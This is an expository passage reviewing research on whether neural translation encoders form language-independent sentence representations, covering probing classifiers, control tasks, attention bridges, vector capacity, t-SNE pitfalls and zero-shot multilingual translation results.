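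The researchers trained encoders to translate English into French, German or Finnish, using about two million sentence pairs per language from the European Parliament. For comparison, they trained others to copy a sentence, write out its grammatical tree, predict the next sentence in a book, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested untrained encoders with random weights. All the encoders started from the same ready-made word vectors.

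The table shows the percentage of correct answers for an encoder that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the highest value of each vector entry across all words. The column for averaged word vectors shows a probe's accuracy without any encoder.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | English-to-French encoder | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
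| Sentence length, in six bands | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
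| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| One word out of place | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

The translation encoder does well on grammar. A probe trained on its vectors can tell whether the subject is singular or plural nine times out of ten, and comes close to the ceiling at identifying the sequence of main phrases. Training on translation also gave better results on most of these tasks than training on natural language inference, which produced vectors that scored 80.7 on subject number.

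The untrained encoder is a sobering comparison. Its average over the ten tasks is 74.9, against 76.3 for the translator. Training matters more in the design closest to the 2014 translators, where the sentence vector is simply the last state. There the average rises from 59.5 without training to 71.6 with it. The two designs translate into French about equally well, with BLEU scores of 27.0 and 27.3, so a BLEU score says little about how easily a probe can read the vectors. (With attention, the same kind of network scored 39.1.)

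A good score on the misplaced-word task can be misleading. Keeping the highest values across the encoder's states gives about 73 percent whether or not the encoder has been trained, while the last state of a trained translator gives 52.0 percent, barely above guessing. The higher score therefore comes from how the encoder combines its states, not from learning to translate. The probe may not be detecting implausibility either. In one sentence, "undermine" had been changed to "reunite" to give "I didn't come here to reunite you", and human judges saw nothing wrong with it. The probe for the untrained encoder correctly classified it as altered, but it also classified as altered 83 percent of the sentences that people had also judged, including many ordinary ones.

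Another reason tense is a poor test is that in 95 percent of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs. A probe can therefore succeed using an average of the word vectors, without finding the main verb. The labels also came from an automatic parser, and a linguist who checked 200 of them agreed with only 85 percent. Some probes score above this estimated ceiling, probably because they reproduce some of the parser's mistakes.

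A low probe score doesn't show that the information is missing from the vectors. An encoder trained so that a decoder can copy the sentence from its vector has to preserve the words. Yet a probe identified which of the 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5 percent of the time from this encoder's vectors, compared with 88.8 percent from an untrained encoder's. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the copying encoder stores the words in a form too complex for the probe. A decoder trained together with the encoder can learn to use such a form.

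The target language made little difference. Encoders trained on French, German and Finnish scored within about two points of one another on nearly every task, even though their BLEU scores ranged from 27.0 for French to 14.7 for Finnish. This is mild evidence against the idea that an encoder trained on one language pair only learns a code suited to the target language. But the properties tested are coarse, and all these languages express them in some way. None of the tasks tests whether the vector distinguishes "his book" from "her book", "it rained" from "it did not rain", or "the man bit the dog" from "the dog bit the man". The results support the part of the content claim that says information about grammar survives in the vector, but they do not test the claim's most important part.

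Conneau and colleagues also tracked the probe scores during training. Most levelled off early while BLEU kept rising, and accuracy on sentence length fell. Much of what improves a translation network late in training must therefore be something these probes don't measure.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself trained, so some of its accuracy may come from learning the task rather than from information the encoder put in the vectors. To estimate how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on a task with random answers in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used the vectors of individual words from ELMo, a language model. The ordinary task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 labels. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary, so "run" had the same label whether it appeared as a noun or a verb. A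 probe can solve this task only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising its label.

They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

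All three probes score about equally well on parts of speech, but the 97.3 percent from the probe with 1,000 units is much weaker evidence that ELMo has organised its vectors by part of speech, because that probe can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of that size scored slightly higher with random rules (93.0) than with real grammar (92.3).

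Controls can also change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. Classifiers predicted them slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have its small lead in accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

The results of Conneau and colleagues hold up fairly well against this worry. For tense and number, they kept the target words in the training sentences out of the test sentences, so memorising words could not help directly. They also repeated the tests using only weighted sums, and most scores hardly changed. The French encoder's score on the subject went from 90.3 to 88.1. The largest drops were in tasks that depend on finer structure, such as tree depth, where the score fell from 51.7 to 45.7.

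Control tasks have also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that random labels make a task unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5 percent on random labels, within 20 points of its score on real parts of speech. By the selectivity measure it was the worst probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that it may be wrong to assume that success with random labels is due to the probe alone. To look up a word's random label, a probe first has to recognise the word, and some vectors make that easier than others.

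A more basic criticism applies whichever control is used. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method and its shortcomings, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes questions about a model's structure from questions about its decisions. Even a selective probe can't explain the translator's decisions, as with the Finnish pronoun, because it doesn't intervene in the translator.

Researchers still use these controls, often adapted to a specific way that a probe could succeed for the wrong reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining language models, presents selectivity as Hewitt and Liang defined it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more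 often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes reported in the main text beat their controls. The average margins for the two models were 0.26 to 0.28, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Better translations, worse vectors

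Probes can be misleading about what matters in a vector, so testing the vectors on whole tasks is also useful. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* used such tests and found that better translation networks had worse vectors. How much this finding means depends on how the networks were designed.

Ordinary attention mixes the encoder's states afresh for every output word. Cífka and Bojar added a step in the encoder that mixes them a fixed number of times, r, before the decoder starts. Each mix has its own set of weights and goes by the name of an attention head. If h_t is the encoder state at word t and α_jt is the weight that head j gives it, the result of head j is

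m_j = Σ_t α_jt h_t

The weights depend only on the English sentence, so with eight heads, every sentence yields eight vectors, whatever its length. Joining them end to end gives one long sentence vector. The decoder then applies ordinary attention to the eight parts. It can focus on one portion of the sentence at a time, but everything it receives comes through the fixed-size representation.

They trained the English-to-Czech versions on 57 million sentence pairs and tested the vectors on ten classification tasks, including the sentiment of film reviews, the type of answer a question calls for, and whether one sentence follows from another. In seven similarity tasks, they measured how well the vectors matched people's ratings of how alike two sentences are, with 1 as a perfect score.

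| Source of the sentence vector | BLEU | Classification, average | Similarity, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state, used to start the decoder | 10.8 | 73.2 | 0.60 |
| Last state, supplied at every output word | 15.5 | 74.4 | 0.60 |
| One head | 14.8 | 73.4 | 0.54 |
| Four heads | 17.1 | 70.8 | 0.39 |
| Eight heads | 18.4 | 70.0 | 0.36 |
| Averaged word vectors, no translator | – | 75.8 | 0.59 |

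Across the Czech models, the measures of meaning had an average correlation of −0.57 with BLEU. Human judges who ranked translations of 200 sentences agreed with BLEU's ordering, so the pattern isn't specific to that score. A test on photograph captions showed the same pattern. Each photograph had five captions by different people, and the researchers checked whether each caption's nearest vector belonged to another caption of the same photograph. It did for 16.1 percent of captions when the vector was the last state supplied at every word, and for 4.6 percent with eight heads.

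The correlation doesn't show that learning to translate well damages the representation of meaning. The models differ in design, and adding heads raised BLEU while lowering the other scores. Design changes that don't involve the number of heads show no such trade-off. Supplying the last state at every output word, for example, improved BLEU by nearly five points and classification by one.

Cífka and Bojar looked for the cause in the heads. They had hoped that one head would focus on the subject, another on the verb, and so on. Instead, the heads in these models divided the sentence by position into roughly equal stretches. This spoils comparisons between sentence vectors. Suppose there are two heads, one for each half of the sentence, and the encoder's states reduce to (1, 0) for Mary and (0, 1) for John. "Mary loves John" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). The passive "John is loved by Mary" reverses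 the names and becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The sentences mean the same, but the cosine between their vectors is 0. The difference in order doesn't hinder the decoder, because it can attend to either part of the vector. The 2014 Google encoder, which had no heads, put active and passive sentences about the card close together.

They also suspected that the training goal was partly responsible. A translation network is scored on putting exact word forms in exact places. If it can do this by following the English closely, training does little to make it represent paraphrases similarly.

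Averaged word vectors scored 75.8 on the classification tasks, while the best translation vector scored 74.4, even though averaging ignores word order and gives "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" the same vector. But most of the tasks are about sentiment, opinion or topic, where word choice reveals much of the answer. On the two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the best translation vectors won by about four points, 70.2 to 66.0 and 82.1 to 78.2. The word vectors were also trained on much more text. The comparison therefore reflects a weakness in the tests as much as in the translation vectors. Conneau and colleagues had found something similar in their own encoders, where the ability to recover individual words from a vector correlated with success on every practical task they tried.

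An encoder trained on inference between sentences produced the strongest vectors in the comparison, which scored 81.7 on classification and 0.70 on similarity. It learned from examples that people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from another. Training on these labels worked better than training on translation for producing vectors that support judgements about meaning.

### The reply from multilingual systems

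A group at the University of Helsinki built a similar layer into multilingual translation networks, with a separate encoder and decoder for each language and one set of attention heads shared by all of them. *Multilingual NMT with a language-independent attention bridge* (2018) describes this shared layer as a neural interlingua. Vázquez, Raganato and colleagues used it in *A Systematic Study of Inner-Attention-Based Sentence Representations in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) to challenge the conclusion that achieving high BLEU scores conflicts with capturing meaning in sentence vectors.

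Increasing the number of heads from 1 to 50 in an English-to-French system raised BLEU from 19.0 to 25.1 and classification accuracy from 71.7 to 73.4. A system with no fixed-size layer reached 25.9 BLEU, and the remaining gap came entirely from sentences of more than 45 words. Training on English, French, German and Spanish in every combination raised accuracy on English sentences to 74.3, although the extra pairs added no English text.

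Systems that translated better therefore also produced vectors that did better on classification. The similarity tests gave the same result as in Prague, with the English-to-French system's score falling from 0.59 to 0.52 as heads were added. Raganato, Vázquez and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of Language-Agnostic Inner-Attention-Based Representations in Machine Translation*, proposed a reason why the two kinds of test gave different results. A trained classifier can learn which entries of a vector matter for its task and ignore the rest. Cosine similarity counts every entry, including information about word order or style that helps the decoder, so differences in these count as differences in meaning.

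The reply is also less direct because Cífka and Bojar joined the heads end to end, whereas Vázquez and colleagues averaged them. In the example with Mary and John, averaging removes the conflict by giving the active and passive sentences the same vector, (0.5, 0.5), but it also gives that vector to "John loves Mary". Real encoder states contain some information about the surrounding words, so averaging them loses less, but the decoder does not mainly work with the averaged vector. Averaged word vectors still stayed ahead on classification, scoring 76.7 over the eight tasks in the Helsinki average.

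The Helsinki researchers also used the multilingual systems to test the shared-code claim. They trained a classifier on vectors of English sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then applied it, unchanged, to vectors from the German, Spanish and French encoders. It was right 65.0 percent of the time in English, 59.0 in German, 58.0 in Spanish and 55.9 in French, where guessing would give about 33. The encoders evidently place much of the relevant information in similar positions, though the drop of six to nine points from English shows that the match is imperfect.

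Sharing a layer was not enough to produce this match. In a smaller experiment with image captions, the researchers trained a system only on translation into and out of English, then tested it on German to French. It scored 0.8 BLEU, which is useless. The German encoder had been trained only with the English decoder, so nothing had pushed its output towards a form the French decoder could use. When the researchers also trained the system to reproduce each sentence in its own language, the score rose to 26.5.

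Members of the group later found that the fixed-size shared layer had no special advantage, and that using one encoder for every language did more to improve translation between pairs left out of training. In *I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You*, Mickus, Vázquez and Attieh (2024) compared six designs on United Nations documents in six languages, using equal computation for each. When they trained only on pairs that included English, the design with the shared layer scored 11.8 BLEU on the remaining pairs. A design with separate encoders and decoders and no shared layer scored 11.7, and one with a single encoder for all languages scored 17.9.

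### How much fits into one vector

Mooney's remark can also be read as a claim that a sentence may contain too much information for a vector of any reasonable size. Kuratov and his co-authors directly tested how much a vector can hold and found that the limit is very high.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, compressed texts into vectors without using an encoder. They froze the weights of a trained language model and put one adjustable vector in front of a text. Then they changed the vector up to 5,000 times so that the model would predict the text more accurately. If the search succeeds, the model can write out the whole passage from the vector alone. They started a new search for each text.

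With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector of 4,096 numbers could hold several pages of a book, or 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words), with at least 99 percent accuracy. The limit was the same for stories published after the model's release, so the model wasn't simply recalling books from its training. The researchers estimated that 128 such vectors would hold all of *The Hobbit*.

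One vector held 792 tokens even when the text consisted of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. Such text is meaningless, and the model can't predict what comes next. The limit is lower than for books because a language model can predict much of a book on its own and needs the vector only for what it would have got wrong.

The researchers measured the vector's own contribution by calculating how many bits it removed from the model's uncertainty about the text. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The reduction averaged 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words, so by this measure the vector holds about as much information about a book's text as about random words.

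These figures allow a rough comparison with the information in a sentence. The model stores each of the 4,096 numbers in 16 bits, so the vector has 65,536 bits, and the search used about 7 percent of them. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so picking one takes at most log2(128,256), or about 17 bits. A sentence of 25 tokens therefore needs at most 425 bits, even if every token is completely unpredictable. Most tokens in a book are fairly predictable, and 4,866 bits over 1,568 tokens is about 3 bits per token, or some 80 bits for the sentence. One vector has room for 11 sentences at 425 bits each, or about 60 at the more realistic 80 bits.

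The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the capacity of the 2014 vectors. Usable capacity in the study's models ranged from about 0.3 to 1.2 bits per number. At those rates, Google's 8,000 numbers would hold between 2,400 and 9,600 bits, and Montreal's 1,000 numbers between 300 and 1,200. A 30-word sentence from Montreal's vocabulary of 30,000 words needs at most 30 × 15 = 450 bits, and much less if it is ordinary English. The rates come from different networks, so they are only a guide, but they suggest that Google's vector had ample room and that even Montreal's was big enough for most sentences.

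However, a vector that holds the text may exist even if no encoder can find it. The search took up to 20 minutes of computing for one long passage. Encoders that produce such vectors in a single pass compress text only about tenfold if it must be reproduced exactly, a hundred times less than the search achieved. The difficulty of learning to encode text in the vector and read it back probably limited the early translation networks.

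A vector that holds every word of a text can still lack the kind of order that a thought vector would need. Kuratov and colleagues ran the search many times for each of several 64-token passages from government reports, with a different random starting point each time. Every run ended with a vector that reproduced the passage perfectly, but the vectors for the same passage lay far apart. Their cosines with one another were almost never above 0.8 and overlapped heavily with the cosines between vectors for different passages. When the researchers moved in a straight line between two vectors for the same passage, the model made mistakes somewhere along every line they examined.

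## Google's multilingual translators and the pairs they never saw

Hinton expected a language-independent code to emerge once a system had to translate among many languages. In 2016 Google built such a system and tested it on language pairs missing from its training data, which researchers call zero-shot translation. For example, a network might be trained to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish, but not Portuguese into Spanish. If it can translate that pair anyway, its encoder has presumably put the Portuguese into a form from which the decoder can write Spanish, as we would expect if the languages shared a code.

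### One network for every pair

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, took an ordinary neural translator with attention and changed only the data. They trained it on several language pairs mixed together and started each input sentence with a marker for the output language, such as 2es for Spanish, but gave no marker for the input language. One encoder read all the languages and one decoder wrote them all, using a shared vocabulary of about 32,000 words and pieces of words.

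Hinton had imagined a separate encoder and decoder for each language. When languages share them, the same weights process Portuguese and Spanish, which makes the network more likely to represent the two alike. Sharing also reduces the number of weights needed. In the largest experiment, one network with 255 million weights handled the same language pairs as twelve separate networks with 3 billion in total, though its BLEU scores were 5.6 percent lower on average. But shared weights don't guarantee a shared code, because different units can still serve different languages.

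The encoder could sometimes handle a sentence that changed language midway. A network trained to translate Japanese and Korean into English translated a sentence that began in Japanese and ended in Korean as "I am a student of Tokyo University", although its training data contained no such mixtures. With some other mixed sentences, it only copied part of the input.

### Portuguese to Spanish without examples

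The table gives the scores for translating Portuguese into Spanish.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based, by way of English | 28.99 |
| Neural, by way of English | 30.91 |
| Neural, trained on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
| Zero-shot, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, trained on the same pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| The same, after some training on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.77 |

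Zero-shot translation scored 6 to 9 points lower than translation through English. If Portuguese and English sentences had the same code, it should have done at least as well, since going through English takes two translations and each can introduce errors. The last row gives the shared-code claim more support. The multilingual network slightly outscored the directly trained system with roughly a tenth of that system's Portuguese–Spanish examples, so it must already have learned most of what it needed before seeing them.

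Adding the reverse directions raised the zero-shot score by 3 points. This surprised Johnson and colleagues, because translating Portuguese into Spanish involves neither Spanish input nor Portuguese output, and they took the gain as a sign of an interlingua. A more ordinary explanation is that the reverse directions forced the network to use the marker for the output language. In the smaller training set, Portuguese input always went into English and English input always went into Spanish, so the network could choose the output language without using the marker. With the reverse directions added, English input could go into either Spanish or Portuguese.

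The network scored 9.14 when translating Spanish directly into Japanese without training examples for that pair, and 18.00 when translating through English. If it used a fully shared code, the gap should be smaller, because it had already learned to translate from Spanish and into Japanese. Zero-shot translation could also do poorly between closely related languages. It scored 16.73 from Ukrainian into Russian, compared with 30.53 for a network also trained on that pair.

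### The interlingua picture

The paper's most famous evidence is a picture made from a network trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. Johnson and colleagues took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and had the network translate each version into the other two. Two of the six directions, Japanese to Korean and Korean to Japanese, were zero-shot. The 444 translations took 9,978 output steps. Each step had its own context vector, which is the mix of encoder states that the decoder uses for that step. The picture shows these 9,978 vectors as points in three dimensions, with a line joining the points of each translation.

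The lines gathered into clusters, each generally containing translations of one sentence. In a close-up of the cluster for "The stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km in altitude", lines from English, Japanese and Korean input run together. Johnson and colleagues called such pictures early evidence of an interlingua.

Part of the clustering would occur in any network with attention. All the context vectors of one translation are mixtures of the same encoder states (about twenty for a twenty-word sentence), so they can't be far apart. The informative part is that lines from different input languages join. But the 74 sentences were not chosen to be hard to tell apart, so an encoder that recorded only the topic, or the numbers 10 and 50, could put all the stratosphere sentences together. The picture doesn't show where a sentence with the two altitudes swapped would appear.

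Google's picture also shows less agreement between languages than a shared code would allow. With a shared code, the context vector should be nearly the same when the decoder writes "car", whether the input had the French *voiture* or the German *Auto*. Stap, Niculae and Monz (2023) use this example in *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens* and point out that the clusters in Google's picture form around sentences, not words.

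Even taken at face value, the picture shows a series of context vectors, each a partial view of a sentence, rather than sentence vectors. Hinton's thought vector was supposed to be a single pattern that exists before the decoder starts.

The paper also includes a counter-example. For the smaller Portuguese–Spanish system, Johnson and colleagues plotted translations of 153 sentences. Many of the zero-shot translations lay in a large region away from the Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish translations of the same sentences, while others lay among those translations. The separated translations tended to have lower BLEU scores.

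To measure this, they calculated the distance between each zero-shot translation's context vectors and those from translating the same sentence between a pair of languages the model was trained on. Translations can differ in length, so they treated each series of vectors as a path, took the same number of evenly spaced points along both paths, and averaged the distances between matching points. The correlation between this distance and the BLEU score was −0.42, so distance accounts for about 18 percent (0.42 squared) of the variation in the score. The relationship is modest, but as the shared-code claim predicts, translations tended to be better when the vectors were closer together.

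### What t-SNE can distort

The pictures were made with t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Hinton himself published in 2008. It tries to keep neighbours together. For points i and j at distance d_ij, it first computes

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

which is the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour if near points were more likely picks than far ones. It then arranges the points on the map so that a similar calculation from their map distances gives nearly the same probabilities. The program sets σ_i separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore come out the same size.

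The formula also removes information about how well separated the clusters are. Suppose two points in the same cluster are a distance of 1 apart and two points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. If we add 1,000 to every squared distance, each exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out in the fraction, and the map stays the same. But the distances are now 31.64 and 31.76, so the clusters are barely separated in the data. Such data can exist if the vectors have enough entries, because we can give each point its own extra entry, with the same large value for that point and zero for every other point.

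*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could have come from data whose clusters are strongly separated or from data whose clusters are separated as weakly as one likes. The paper also gives an example in which a third of the data are outliers and the map shows two neat clusters. Earlier theoretical work had proved that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters, but a reader who has only the map can't tell whether the data had such clusters.

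Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, two of the people behind Google's picture, also co-wrote a guide to how such maps can mislead. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) warned that these images are "tempting to misread". They showed that the sizes of clusters and the distances between them can be meaningless, and that random data can appear to form clusters.

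The English, Japanese and Korean map is therefore decent evidence that a context vector's nearest neighbours often come from translations of the same sentence. It doesn't show how near they are, or how much farther away the other sentences lie. For the same reason, the distance between the separate Portuguese–Spanish region and the rest may be an artefact. The correlation of −0.42 is more reliable because Johnson and colleagues calculated it from the original vectors of 1,024 numbers.

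### A hundred languages compared

A later Google study, *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019), directly measured the overlap between languages in a transformer that translated between English and 102 other languages. The model was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs. For the comparison, the researchers used about 3,000 test sentences that were available in every language.

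Their measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), compares two languages, such as Spanish and Turkish. For each language, they averaged the encoder's states over the words of each sentence to make a table with one row per sentence. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each table varied most, keeping enough of them to cover 99 percent of the variation. Next, they used canonical correlation analysis to find a weighted sum of the Spanish columns and a weighted sum of the Turkish columns that rose and fell together as closely as possible from sentence to sentence. They repeated this to find further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The SVCCA score is the average of all these correlations.

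A score of 1 means that a fixed linear rule converts one language's code into the other's, not that the two codes are the same. If the French code were the English one rotated, the score would be 1 even if the vectors for matching sentences had a cosine of 0. So a low score is stronger evidence against a shared code than a high score is for one.

When the output language was English, the scores between input languages rose from layer to layer, but at the top of the encoder the languages were still "far from perfectly aligned", in the paper's words. Languages of the same family overlapped most, and the Slavic, Germanic, Romance and Turkic languages formed groups, often with recognisable branches. Spelling was not the main reason for this grouping. Croatian and Serbian share no word pieces, because Croatian uses the Latin alphabet and Serbian the Cyrillic, yet they were each other's closest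 neighbours and practically coincided at the top of the encoder. Similar alphabets mattered more in the lower layers.

The grouping by language family suggests that the encoder uses grammar and patterns of word use that related languages share. This helps translation, especially for languages with little data. But if the vectors encoded only meaning, a Spanish sentence should be no closer to its Portuguese translation than to its Turkish one.

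The results for English input are even harder to reconcile with a thought vector. Higher in the encoder, the states for a single English sentence diverged according to the output language. This is possible because the encoder's input includes a marker for that language. The encoder apparently starts preparing the French or Turkish sentence before the decoder has produced a word. Kudugunta and colleagues concluded that the boundary between encoding and decoding is blurry. When they compared states word by word without averaging them, the divergence disappeared in the top layer but not below it. They thought the disappearance was probably an artefact of this cruder comparison, since words in different positions don't correspond across languages.

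### Naming the language from one context vector

If context vectors were independent of language, nobody could tell the input language from one of them. Carlos Mullov tested this in a 2017 bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Inspection of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. Mullov trained translators on all 20 pairings of English, German, Dutch, Italian and Romanian, then trained probes to identify the language pair from a single context vector. Probes that used only weighted sums were right in 86 to 96 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

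The probes identified the output language almost perfectly, as expected, because the decoder's state helps determine the context vector. More interestingly, their accuracy on the input language was nearly as high. In one translator it rose from 86 to 92 percent with further training, while BLEU rose from 11 to 15, so better translation did not make the languages harder to distinguish. Mullov's translator received a language label on every input word, which made the probing task easier than it would have been with Google's system.

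Mullov then looked for what the probes were detecting. He had the translator produce the same English sentences from German and from Dutch input, so that the context vectors matched step by step. He then learned one fixed vector b that moved the German vectors towards the Dutch ones. After he added b, the probe classified 88 percent of the German vectors as Dutch. The same b also worked when the output was Italian. Across all language combinations, adding such a vector changed the apparent input language as intended in 90.9 percent of cases.

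These additions were small. Adding b reduced the average distance between matching German and Dutch vectors only from 6.939 to 6.912. The information that identifies a language can therefore be a small constant offset that a probe finds easily but that is perhaps irrelevant to the decoder. Mullov allowed that sentences might still be arranged by meaning. His experiment rules out identical codes, but two codes that differ mainly by a constant would still be close to what Hinton had in mind. To judge how close these were, we would need to compare the remaining distance of 6.9 with the distance between unrelated sentences.

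Johnson and colleagues had run a similar experiment on the output marker. They fed the network a blend of the vectors for two markers, (1 − w) × Japanese + w × Korean, and gradually increased w. For one English sentence, the output stayed Japanese up to w = 0.56, mixed the two languages at 0.58 and was Korean from 0.60 on. It did not become a language halfway between the two. When they blended the Russian and Belarusian markers, the output for another sentence passed through Ukrainian as the weight shifted from Russian to Belarusian.

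### Why the untrained pairs failed

*A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that zero-shot translation generally remained worse than translation through English. One reason was that the network often produced text in the wrong language.

Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, counted how often this happened. They trained a network on English-French and English-German pairs, then had it translate between French and German.

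| Direction | Output in English | Output in German | Output in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to French | 14% | 25% | 60% |
| French to German | 12% | 54% | 34% |

A quarter of the German sentences came out in German, mostly copied, and 14 percent came out in English. In training, German and French input had always been translated into English, so the output language for either had never depended on the marker. The smaller Portuguese–Spanish system may have had the same weakness.

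Across all sentences, the zero-shot translations scored 8 to 9 points below translations routed through English. When only sentences that came out in the right language were scored, the gap shrank to 0.5 points in one direction and 2.7 in the other. Much of the apparent failure to share meaning therefore came from output in the wrong language. A network can score low on zero-shot translation even if its code is mostly shared across languages.

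Arivazhagan and colleagues argued that the remaining gap arose because a network with enough capacity can divide its dimensions among the languages and fit the trained directions separately. To test this, they randomly switched off 30 percent of the network's activity at each training step instead of 10 percent, which makes it harder for the network to rely on specialised units and so pushes it to share them across languages. This raised German to French from 17.00 to 21.57 BLEU but lowered English to French from 32.68 to 29.64.

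### Forcing the languages together

Researchers at Amazon built an interlingua into the network. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (Lu, Keung and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which each language has its own encoder and decoder, and all languages share one recurrent layer between the encoders and decoders. This layer turns a sentence of any length into 50 vectors of 512 numbers each. The decoder receives no other information about the input, and the shared layer receives no marker for the source or target language.

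The design alone did not produce an interlingua. When Lu and colleagues trained the system only on translation into and out of English, it scored below 1 BLEU when translating between French and Russian. Their remedy was to train it also to reproduce each sentence in its own language, so that the English decoder had to work from English, French and Russian input. The group in Helsinki found the same problem with its shared layer and used the same remedy.

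They tested the result on United Nations documents. The scores for the other systems come from earlier experiments by another group.

| Direction | Google's design, zero-shot | Shared layer, zero-shot | By way of English | Trained on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to Russian | 8.77 | 18.24 | 20.87 | 28.29 |
| Russian to French | 9.76 | 21.61 | 27.34 | 33.26 |
| Spanish to Chinese | 8.62 | 17.66 | 26.03 | 32.36 |
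| Chinese to Spanish | 6.13 | 18.66 | 26.01 | 32.69 |
| Spanish to French | 15.04 | 30.08 | 31.84 | 41.38 |
| French to Spanish | 14.37 | 31.94 | 32.93 | 44.49 |

The shared layer at least doubled Google's scores, but it came close to matching translation through English only between Spanish and French. Between Spanish and Chinese, it scored 7 to 8 points lower. If the layer held meaning in a language-neutral form, the gap should not have been so much larger for distant languages than for close ones.

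Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate positive from negative English reviews of restaurants and businesses, then applied it unchanged to vectors from German and French reviews. It was right for 89.2 percent of the German reviews and 91.1 percent of the French. A classifier that always answered "positive" would have done nearly as well, because 86.7 percent of the German reviews and 88.5 percent of the French were positive.

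Arivazhagan and colleagues kept Google's shared encoder and changed what the network was trained to do. They added a term to the training formula:

loss = translation error + λ × distance between the codes of translations

In the simpler version, the encoder reads both an English sentence and its French or German translation. The program reduces each sentence to one vector by keeping the highest value of each vector entry across all words. The distance between the two sentences is 1 minus the cosine between their vectors, and the number λ sets how much this distance counts. In a second version, a separate network is trained to distinguish English vectors from the others, and the encoder is trained to make it fail. French and German are never compared with each other, but they move closer together because both move towards English.

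| System | German to French | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, translation training only | 17.00 | 11.84 |
| Zero-shot, cosine term added | 25.85 | 20.18 |
| Zero-shot, codes made hard to tell apart | 26.00 | 20.39 |
| By way of English, same network | 26.25 | 20.18 |
| Separate networks trained on machine-made pairs | 29.04 | 21.66 |

Zero-shot translation now matched translation through English, and quality in the trained directions did not fall. The model also stopped producing output in the wrong language. This is the best evidence in the early work that a shared code helps, because the researchers changed the degree of sharing and the translations improved. The correlation in Google's paper, by contrast, could have arisen because hard sentences get both unusual codes and bad translations.

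But the same experiment counts against Hinton's expectation that translation would be enough to create a shared code. Arivazhagan and colleagues tracked the context vectors of 100 sentences during ordinary training. The vectors for different input languages moved closer together at first, then stopped while still some way apart. They moved closer again only when training included the extra term.

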